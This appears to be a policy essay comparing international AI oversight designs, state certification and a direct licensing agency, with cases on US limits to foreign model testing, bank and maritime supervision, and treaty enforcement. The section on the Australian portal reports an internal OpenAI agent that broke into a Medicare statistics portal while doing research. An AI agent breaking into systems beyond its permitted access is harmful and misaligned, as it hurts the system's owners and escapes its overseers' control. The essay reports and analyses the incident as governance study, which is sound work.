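In September 2026, the US government showed how easily a home state can shut out foreign testers, even those of a close ally. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

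Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for approved partners only, and did not give it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

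Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official added that the developers were American companies and that the government had followed this policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

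Politico described this as a request, though some news outlets called it a ban. The government had used formal powers in June to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It feared that the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia could get hold of the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). After that, companies had good reason to treat a request as more than advice. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that developers would need government approval for their lists of partners allowed to use their most capable cyber models. A White House official insisted that participation was "voluntary".

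How much access Britain lost is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the American request, but de Zoete's letter does not give the company's reason. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

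The United States reversed its position in October. On the 11th, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption had begun more than three weeks earlier.

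Narayan credited British talks with the US government and developers, including a gathering hosted by King Charles, but did not promise that the access would last. When asked, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The access has continued since. In December the institute published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said it had supplied a pre-release version. The model solved the institute's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The testers had expected the test to last for months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences immediately. A government that tests such a model early can start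 protecting its own networks sooner, which helps explain why the United States wanted to go first.

This concern is separate from trade secrets, and confidentiality rules for inspectors would not remove it. An international agency would have to decide which government to tell first when it learns that a model can break into widely used software. If it told every member at once, some might attack before others had repaired their systems. If it told the home state first, the other members would have to accept the delay that Britain faced in September.

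Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the institute a legal right to see models. A British law could punish a developer that sold an untested model in Britain, but it could not force the US government to let the model leave the country. A treaty would give testers a stronger claim, because a home state that blocked them would be breaking an agreement instead of withdrawing a favour. The testers would still need that state's cooperation to get the model.

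Certification would be less vulnerable to such a block, because auditors could still examine the American regulator's staff, procedures and penalties without early access to any model. But other countries would have to rely on American tests. The British case suggests that a home state can block direct oversight by withholding the model, and that under certification it could still block any independent check of its regulator's judgement.

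### American and Chinese positions

The US government rejects international control of AI, and its objections would apply to both designs. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

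The Trump administration accepts some supervision of AI developers. On 9 October 2026, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times, and the government plainly wants to test frontier models itself. It objects mainly to foreigners having authority over American companies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes a policy in which access to American models depends on how an ally can help the United States win the AI race. On that view, the United States can bargain with the right to examine a model, and would lose that bargaining power if it granted the right permanently by treaty.

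China speaks more favourably of international institutions. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the United Nations on establishing "an international institution to govern AI". In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI, not as an inspectorate.

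The 2023 initiative also says that countries supplying AI abroad should "respect other countries' national sovereignty", and it opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. China could cite the first principle to object to foreign inspectors in its laboratories, and the second to object to a group of certified states that refused to trade with outsiders. China's support for a UN institution is therefore compatible with support for one that sets common standards, but it is weak evidence that China would accept either kind of oversight of its own developers.

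## Companies that operate in several countries

Both designs are easiest to apply to a company that does all its work in one country. But as Biometric Update points out, developers may build a system in one country and host it in another for users worldwide, under different rules in each place.

A hypothetical developer has its legal seat in state A. Its researchers design and test models in a laboratory in B. It trains them in a rented data centre in C and sells the finished model in D. A customer in D asks the model, working as an agent, to compare freight prices. The agent breaks into a port's booking system in E and puts it out of action for two days. A is the home state. B and C are *host states*, where the developer has staff or uses data centres. D is only a market, and the developer has no presence in E.

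### Who checks what under certification

Suppose states A, B, C and D are all certified and apply the IAIO's three licences, for companies, models and data centres. A would license the company and C the data centre. It is less clear which state would license the model. Trager and colleagues leave penalties to the state with jurisdiction over the firm, but A, B and C each have jurisdiction over part of this project.

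| Activity | State that would check it | What that state might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company from A | A, through the company licence | B supervises daily work in the laboratory |
| Designing and testing the model in B | A or B, through the model licence | The other state has checked the tests |
| Training the model in C | C, through the data-centre licence | A knows the full size of the training run |
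| Selling the model in D | D, through its import rules | A's certificate means that someone examined this model |
| Breaking into the port's system in E | E, under its criminal and civil law | A will make the developer hand over its records |

The most dangerous gap is between A and B. A's regulator receives the developer's test report, but the tests took place in B, so it may assume that B has confirmed them. B's regulator may leave the developer's local office alone because the company is foreign and already has a licence from A. An IAIO auditor who visited only one of the two countries might find nothing wrong.

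C's regulator has a similar problem. The data centre is not allowed to serve an unlicensed company, so its operator checks the developer's licence, which A issued. The operator then reports the training run to C's regulator. A needs that report to confirm that the run matched the developer's plan, but will receive it only if C passes it on.

A developer could avoid needing a licence by splitting a training run between two countries. Suppose a model needs a licence above 10^26 FLOP. The developer trains it in country C for 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then copies the unfinished model to a data centre in country D and trains it for another 7 × 10^25. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but neither regulator has seen a run above the threshold. Trager and colleagues expect reports from data centres to help regulators notice runs split among several providers. If the providers are in different countries, someone has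 to combine their reports.

Under conditional market access, D would admit only AI products whose supply chains lay entirely in certified jurisdictions, so the developer could not train its model in an uncertified country and still sell it in D. But even if all four countries were certified, the IAIO's standard would have to specify which regulator should read the test results. The simplest rule would make A responsible for the developer's work everywhere and require B and C to tell A what they find.

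### Home and host supervisors of banks

Bank supervisors have tried to divide this work since the 1970s. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 and caused losses abroad, supervisors from the main financial centres formed the Basel Committee. A year later they agreed on principles, which became known as the Concordat, meant to ensure that no bank's foreign office escaped supervision. The home supervisor was mainly responsible for the solvency of a branch, since a branch is legally part of the bank. The host supervisor was mainly responsible for a subsidiary, which is a separate company under local law.

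When Italy's Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, the Italian authorities would not support its Luxembourg subsidiary. Luxembourg had not supervised the subsidiary as a bank, because it was legally a holding company. The Basel Committee revised its Concordat in 1983 to emphasise *consolidated supervision*, in which the home supervisor examines the whole group, including its foreign operations. But the Concordat was only guidance. According to the Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992), members had undertaken to work towards it with the means available to them.

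The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exploited this weakness on a much larger scale. It operated in 72 countries, with a holding company in Luxembourg, its main banking subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers in London. Ledger Insights' *Comptroller sees crypto regulatory lessons in failure of BCCI Bank* quotes Michael Hsu, then acting head of a US banking regulator, who said that no home regulator had the authority and responsibility to assess the whole bank. Luxembourg was formally the home state, but BCCI did almost all its business elsewhere.

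Host supervisors could see even less. In 1989 and 1990 the US Federal Reserve looked into whether BCCI secretly controlled an American banking group. BCCI denied it, and by the Federal Reserve's account, nothing in the records it had at the time disproved the denial. Regulators in several countries closed the bank in July 1991, after its auditors reported large-scale fraud. Ministers told Parliament that a British inquiry had found no conspiracy by the Bank of England but had concluded that its supervision was deficient in certain respects (Hansard, 1992).

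The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with four minimum standards. Each international banking group should have a capable home authority that supervises it as a whole. A bank should need consent from both its home and host supervisors before it opens a foreign office. Home supervisors should have the right to collect information from those offices. If a host supervisor finds that these conditions are not met, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

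These standards would considerably improve supervision in the five-state example. A would need to see the laboratory's records in B and the training records in C. Before letting the developer in, B and C would have to satisfy themselves that A could supervise it. They might judge this using the criteria in a Hong Kong document, *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, which include whether the home supervisor can collect information worldwide, share it with hosts, and stop a bank from opening in particular jurisdictions. If A had the last of these powers, it could forbid its developer to train in a country that would not share training records.

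Banks remained hard to supervise, however. The law-journal article *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992) argued that the new rules were difficult to implement and left gaps that banks could use to avoid regulation. In the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), supervisors from the Committee and from offshore centres were still proposing ways to overcome obstacles to the standards. One common obstacle was bank secrecy law, which could stop a host supervisor from sharing information with the home supervisor. Trade-secret and national-security laws could similarly stop supervisors from sharing information about AI developers.

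Supervisors also meet in *supervisory colleges*, one for each large international bank. The home supervisor normally chairs the college, and members exchange information and coordinate inspections. The G20 called for colleges for all major cross-border banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A college for the developer could bring together the regulators of A, B, C and D, who might have caught the split training run just by comparing figures. Such a college would cost little, and the IAIO could make participation a condition of certification.

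But a college has no powers of its own, so it depends on at least one member having the authority and the will to act. Supervisors set up a college for BCCI in the late 1980s, and it did not uncover the fraud. Toronto Centre's *Risk Based Supervision of Cross Border Groups* also notes that a financial group may include companies that nobody regulates in some of the countries where they operate. AI developers could have similar affiliates, such as a subsidiary that only collects training data.

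### Flags of convenience

Making a company's home state responsible for it works badly if the company can choose a lax state. Shipowners have been able to do this for about a century. Under the law of the sea, the state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for its safety and crew. The governing treaty requires a "genuine link" between the ship and that state but does not define one, so owners can register ships under a *flag of convenience*, in a country where they neither live nor do much business. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. Some registers open to foreign owners are competent, but others have attracted owners through low fees and weak checks.

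In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled its whole cargo of oil. In 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Their inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. The authorities share inspection results, inspect ships more often if they fly flags with poor records, and can ban ships that keep failing.

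D could treat foreign models in much the same way. It could test a sample of them regardless of A's certification, share the results with other markets, and test more models from countries whose developers often failed the tests. The IAIO could use failures by A's developers as evidence about A's regulator.

The comparison has limits. A ship has to enter port to unload, while customers in D can use a model over the internet without its developer having a presence there. Testing the model on arrival in D also wouldn't prevent accidents during training or testing in B and C, or protect E if the developer sold nothing in E.

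E could still use its courts. In 1999 the tanker Erika broke apart off Brittany. It flew the Maltese flag, an Italian classification society had certified it, and the French oil company Total had chartered it. French courts convicted both Total and the Italian society, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012, almost 13 years after the ship broke apart. France had an advantage that E might lack, because Total was a French company.

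### The agent in the Australian portal

Australia was in E's position in 2026. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

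OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tips. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, three months after the break-in.

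Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone unnoticed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

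Under certification, the American regulator would have been responsible for making OpenAI look for and report such incidents, if the standard covered models in internal use. The IAIO could have asked whether that regulator knew about the breach in August and, if so, why Australia didn't. Under direct oversight, OpenAI would have reported to the agency, which would have warned Australia. Neither design would have helped until OpenAI noticed the breach, unless someone else was monitoring its agents.

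Australian companies already have to disclose certain intrusions within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If the same limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Australia would have known about the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The warning also has to reach the right people. An international agency could keep a list of contacts who answer at any hour, which would be useful even if the agency never inspected anyone.

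Ministers asked a task force to examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether existing law suited AI agents at all, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In November the government announced that it would require developers to report such incidents and would set up a regulator able to test models itself, as HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports. Australia has some leverage over OpenAI because the company sells there. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and some of those organisations may be in countries with much less leverage.

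### The suspension of Fable 5

The American order to Anthropic in June had effects far beyond the United States. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the restriction from 12 June to 30 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. On that wording, access depended on nationality, so an American in Paris could have kept it.

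Dividing users by nationality is awkward because a company can usually guess which country a customer is in, but can't determine their nationality from their location. This is why Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. To build these controls, developers would have to collect passports or similar documents from very large numbers of people.

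In the five-state example, an order like this from A would lock B's citizens out of their own laboratory's model and cut off every customer in D, even if B and D thought the model safe. Anthropic said that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but Britain had no say in the suspension. Anthropic also disputed the evidence, saying that in the demonstration it had seen, the weakness exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could find.

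Certification would not prevent such an order, because an IAIO would check whether a state's rules were strict enough, and A would be acting more strictly than the standard required. A treaty could require A to explain the danger to B and D and to review the order within a fixed time. These requirements would help because a hospital or power company in D might depend on the model. But A would probably insist on acting first and explaining later if it thought an attack was imminent.

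### One licence for all five states

Under direct oversight, the developer would apply to one agency with one training plan and one set of test results, so there would be no doubt about whether A or B should read the results. The agency could add up the computing power used in C and D. D could accept the agency's approval without having to judge A's regulator, and E would know whom to ask about the agent.

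The agency would still need the cooperation of several governments. B would have to admit inspectors to the laboratory, and C to the data centre. A would have to show them the company's records and enforce decisions against its directors. D would have to admit them if the finished model ran on servers there. No part of the company would be in E, but investigators would need logs from the port's computers, and E's police might be reluctant to share them.

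If C refused to join, a licence could not give inspectors access to the data centre there. The agency would have to forbid licensed developers from training in C, much as certified states would refuse products from an uncertified country. National laws would also still apply under a single licence. D could ban the model, E could prosecute the company, and A could block access under its export laws unless it had given up that power by treaty.

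### Seabed miners and their sponsors

The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, already deals directly with companies in this way. A company that wants to explore there signs a contract with the Authority, but a member state must also sponsor the company and use national law to make sure it complies. In 2011 an international tribunal advised that a sponsor is liable for damage only if its failure to supervise the company properly caused the damage. The judges held poor and rich sponsors to the same standard, partly to discourage "sponsoring States of convenience".

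An AI agency could copy this arrangement by requiring A to sponsor the developer. A would then have to supervise the developer's work in B and C as well, and could not use the agency's licence as an excuse for failing to do so. Under the tribunal's rule, however, nobody would have to compensate the port in E if A had done everything reasonable and the developer could not pay.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has also shown how a miner might get around the Authority. Two of its subsidiaries have exploration contracts, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. In April 2025 it applied for a US permit through an American subsidiary. The United States is not a member of the Authority and has its own licensing system under a 1980 law, as Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* explains. In January 2026 NOAA, the responsible US agency, issued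 a rule that combined the reviews for exploration licences and mining permits.

The company expects a final decision by the end of March 2027 and says that NOAA has found its applications fully compliant, according to S&P Global. It still has some ties with the Authority. *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reports that it recently submitted almost ten years of exploration data to the Authority's database. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining, argues that the Authority has a legal duty to investigate whether the two subsidiaries took part in the American application and broke their contracts.

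The company probably wanted to avoid delay as well as find easier rules. The Authority's members were still arguing over oversight and royalties and had not adopted the regulations that commercial mining would need, so the company could not have got a mining contract from the Authority in 2025. An AI agency that spent years drafting its rules would give developers the same reason to look elsewhere. If the United States stayed out, the agency would also have a bigger problem than the Authority does, because most leading AI developers outside China are already American, whereas The Metals Company had to set up an American route.

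### Do AI companies move to escape regulation?

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to countries with fewer restrictions, a practice known as *regulatory arbitrage*. He names no developer that has done so.

Companies have trained models abroad because of regulation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. But both companies went abroad for better chips, and they kept their headquarters in China. This is good evidence that companies can move training when they have enough to gain, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to avoid safety rules.

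Stability AI, a London company, trained its image generator abroad. Getty Images sued it in Britain for using Getty's photographs in the training, but dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The location of the computers therefore greatly affected Stability's liability, although this does not prove that Stability chose the location for that reason.

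Moving a legal base is rarer but does happen. The start-up behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, apparently to make it easier to work with American investors and suppliers. China still claimed authority over the company when Meta agreed to buy it that December, and its commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. Manus relied largely on other companies' models, so it is not an example of a frontier developer moving.

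Companies more often threaten to leave, or hold back a product. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new Llama models that could process images, which it could do without relocating any staff, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

Some evidence also suggests that developers will tolerate stricter rules. TimesLIVE reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in what would be some of Australia's largest data centres, although the government had refused to exempt AI training from copyright law and was preparing AI legislation. Those projects were still waiting for official clearance in September, so the companies could still withdraw. Cheap electricity, available chips and local customers may matter more to them than the safety rules.

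None of these cases involves a frontier developer that moved its legal base to avoid safety regulation. This is only mildly reassuring, because there has been little binding safety regulation to avoid. Even the EU's rules became enforceable only in August 2026, and a company that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to follow them if it kept its European customers.

If stricter rules drive work away, new data centres will probably go first, since a developer can build its next one in a laxer country without moving its headquarters or dismissing anyone. Governments might also weaken their rules in advance to keep a company that would have stayed anyway. Trager and colleagues worry about such competition between states, and also suggest that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips and where they are. With such a register, the IAIO would detect training moving to another country much sooner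 than it would from a list of companies' legal addresses, but it could not tell whether governments had relaxed their rules to prevent a move.

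## Penalties for states and companies that fail

In the design by Trager and colleagues, a state that lost its certificate would be penalised through trade, and the IAIO would have no power to fine it. Certified states would refuse to import or sell AI products unless every country in the supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to supply uncertified states with models and with inputs such as specialised chips. The import ban is the firmer part of this conditional market access. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes it a standard that certified states must meet, and mentions a ban on chip exports as another that members could add.

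A government has more reason to refuse a dangerous import than to refuse an export. In 2015 a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, and Britain stopped all flights to and from the resort's airport without an order from any international body. British travel companies lost business, but British passengers were safer, so Britain had a reason to act even if no other country did.

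A state that refuses to sell chips loses the sale, while every country shares the benefit of its refusal. It may also lose the customer to a less scrupulous seller. Trager and colleagues point to existing export-control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow a "no undercut" policy to stop buyers from shopping around for a willing exporter.

### Enforcement as a condition of certification

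*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes "basic" from "strong" enforcement. In the basic version, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

The strong version is meant to solve a free-rider problem. Punishing another state is expensive, so each government would like the others to do it, and often nobody does. If a government's own law already requires the punishment, a government that wants to keep trading with the offender has to change that law and risk its own certificate, or persuade other members to change the IAIO's rules. Trager and colleagues say this reverses the usual logic "to some extent", because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing.

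The qualification is needed because the trade ban starts only after the IAIO decides to withdraw a certificate. Governments that expect to lose from a ban could press the IAIO's board to find the offender compliant or give it more time. Automatic enforcement would increase that pressure, because each withdrawal would cost the members more.

Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that a key state's exit could set off a cascade in which the strong version fell back to the basic one, "if it survived at all". They think the departure of a few large markets might be enough to cause this.

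The paper doesn't trace how refusals might spread, but an invented example shows one way. A member buys most of its AI from the state that has left. Cutting off that trade would cost it $12 billion a year, and losing its own certificate would cost it $20 billion. It will cut off the trade only if the chance of losing its certificate for refusing is above 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. While every other member obeys, that chance is probably close to 1. Once two or three members have refused, the IAIO can hardly expel them all, so the chance falls and the next government has more reason to refuse.

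If the state that left had been a minor supplier, whose products the member could replace for $0.2 billion, a chance of 0.01 would have been enough. Strong enforcement would therefore be most reliable against the states whose AI the others need least.

A system that certifies states would also be harder to launch, because governments would have to commit in advance to punishing states they may depend on. In its favour, Trager and colleagues report that requiring enforcement through domestic law has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

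### When compliance pays

A rough test shows when the threat would work. Let *p* be the chance that a state's partners enforce the trade restrictions, *L* the trade it would lose if they did, and *C* the cost of complying with the standard. A state that cares only about the money complies if

p × L > C

Suppose a state would lose $20 billion if its partners carried out their threat, and compliance would cost it $3 billion. Complying is then cheaper on average if *p*, the probability that the partners act, exceeds 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15. If the state thought its partners had an even chance of acting, its expected loss would be $10 billion, more than three times the cost of complying. The threat can therefore work even if nobody is sure that the partners would carry it out.

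Suppose the world's main supplier of AI would lose $100 billion in trade, and compliance would cost its much bigger industry $15 billion. The required chance is still 0.15, but the actual chance is likely to be much lower. When an ordinary state loses its certificate, its customers buy from someone else, but the main supplier's customers would have to give up the best models and rebuild the software that depends on them, and they might face retaliatory tariffs. If *p* fell to 0.05, the expected loss would be $5 billion, a third of the cost of compliance, so the supplier would do better to break the rules.

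*L* should also include only the trade that a certificate would protect. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China for reasons unrelated to an IAIO. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving such chips. If China could not get the chips either way, the threat to withhold them would give it no reason to comply. The United States would have to offer to relax some of its controls in return for compliance, and that bargain would be much harder to strike.

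The test leaves out motives other than trade. A government may want safe AI for its own citizens and comply without any threat. Another may believe that frontier AI will decide its military future, so a loss of $20 billion, or even $100 billion, might not persuade it to comply.

### What grey-listing costs a country

The Financial Action Task Force provides the best evidence of how an international body's negative assessment can harm a country. Its grey list does not formally restrict transactions, but foreign banks and investors may still do less business with a listed country, because dealing with it means more checks and more risk of trouble with their own regulators.

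Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. They estimate that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the gray list. They compare quarterly flows with quarterly GDP, so a country with an annual GDP of $400 billion would lose about $7.6 billion in inflows in a quarter. They also found that inflows dropped sharply around the time of listing and then recovered, and they think investors may have overreacted at first.

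Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, report a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, which would be $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion in the same country. A lower estimate is to be expected, because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation. When a country left the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows came back, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

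Earlier findings were less clear. Kida and Paetzold cite Kudrle's study of 38 tax havens, which found little systematic effect on bank flows, and work by Balakina and co-authors on 126 countries, which found no consistent effect on total foreign bank claims. Collin and co-authors used monthly payment records and found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad. The newer studies use more frequent data than the annual figures in much of the older work and control for more of the other factors that move capital. Listing therefore probably has a cost, although its size remains uncertain.

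This is somewhat encouraging for an IAIO, because banks penalized listed countries without waiting for governments to agree on sanctions. But banks avoid those countries partly because their own regulators might punish them for doing business there. A hospital that used an uncertified model would face no similar risk unless the law made it liable for using one.

The evidence is weakest for the countries that matter most to frontier AI. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies, and Kida and Paetzold excluded China because of its size and other unusual features. Neither paper shows how a listing would affect the United States or China. Lagarda and Verastegui also warn that their results concern financial pressure and do not show that listing reduces money laundering.

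### Which treaties work

Steven Hoffman and co-authors reviewed the evidence on treaties more broadly in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of international treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Two of the team, Poirier and Hoffman, summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

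Among those other treaties, one design feature, enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body), was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. An agency of either kind that could only inspect and publish would therefore probably achieve little. This applies both to an IAIO whose members never restricted trade and to a body of inspectors that could not stop a release.

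Trager and colleagues cite the review to support conditional market access, saying that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work. That goes a little beyond the evidence. The successful treaties were about trade and finance, where each government gains something from the other side's compliance, whereas an AI safety agreement with trade penalties would still be about safety. The finding on enforcement supports the IAIO more directly, but it is a correlation, and governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

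In the review, treaties made in smaller forums or through economic organisations such as the OECD seemed to do better, while those made through UN agencies had no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. These findings favour starting the IAIO with a few major players, as proposed, over waiting for all 193 UN members.

### Fining a company or shutting it out

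Under direct oversight, the penalty falls on the company that broke the rules. The agency could withdraw its licence, and governments could fine it or keep its model out of their markets. The EU can already do both. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

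The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, a company could owe at most 3% of its turnover, so the maximum for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion is $1.2 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

Like the state, the company can compare the expected penalty with what it would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose it skips a safety test and releases a model three months early. If this raises its revenue by 10% for the quarter, it takes in an extra $1 billion, of which perhaps half is profit. A fine of $1.2 billion will deter it if the chance of being caught and fined is above 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 42%. But if the early release also wins customers who stay, and the total gain is $1.5 billion, the fine is too small to deter the company even if it is sure to be caught and fined.

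Exclusion from the market is a stronger threat. Suppose the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU and the Commission keeps it out for six months. It loses $4 billion in sales and, at the same margin, $2 billion in profit. The maximum fine brings the total loss to $3.2 billion, so a chance of about 47% of incurring both penalties is enough to outweigh a gain of $1.5 billion.

An international agency could do still more damage by withdrawing a model's licence worldwide. If the model brought in half of the company's revenue, six months without it would cost $5 billion in profit, and a chance of just over 30% would be enough. These figures apply only if the regulator imposes the full penalty, but EU law requires fines to be proportionate, and a first offender might pay much less.

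Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said that global competition was tough and that some companies under pressure might release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal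 proceedings. The Commission has moved quickly for a new regulator, but a developer could profit from a three-month lead long before any fine arrives.

Certifying states may not deter individual companies from skipping tests. When a state loses its certificate, all of its AI companies suffer, so the company that skipped the test bears only part of the harm and might still gain overall. The national regulator would therefore need to impose fines large enough to deter companies, and the IAIO's auditors would have to check that it does.

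### Referral to the Security Council

The IAEA's strongest penalty is to report a state to the UN Security Council, which can authorise force or impose economic sanctions that every UN member must enforce. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could report a government to the Council for sheltering a dangerous project.

A Security Council decision on sanctions needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it, even when that member is the one accused.

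In nuclear cases, penalties have depended heavily on the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the board reported Syria for secretly building what was very likely a reactor. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council imposed no penalty.

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and both countries can veto Security Council action, so a referral would be nearly useless against them. It might work against a smaller country that let a foreign developer train a banned model, if no permanent member was protecting that country. Even then, a delay like the ten months the Council took over Iran would be a long time in AI. Trager and colleagues call the process "highly politicized" and cite the need for faster responses as a reason to prefer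 their own design.

### Limits from trade law

Trade restrictions raise their own legal problem, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate arbitrarily against one another's products. Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether WTO rules cover AI. If they do, a government can defend a restriction as necessary to protect life or health. WTO judges then apply a necessity test, in which they consider how important the goal is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much the restriction limits trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

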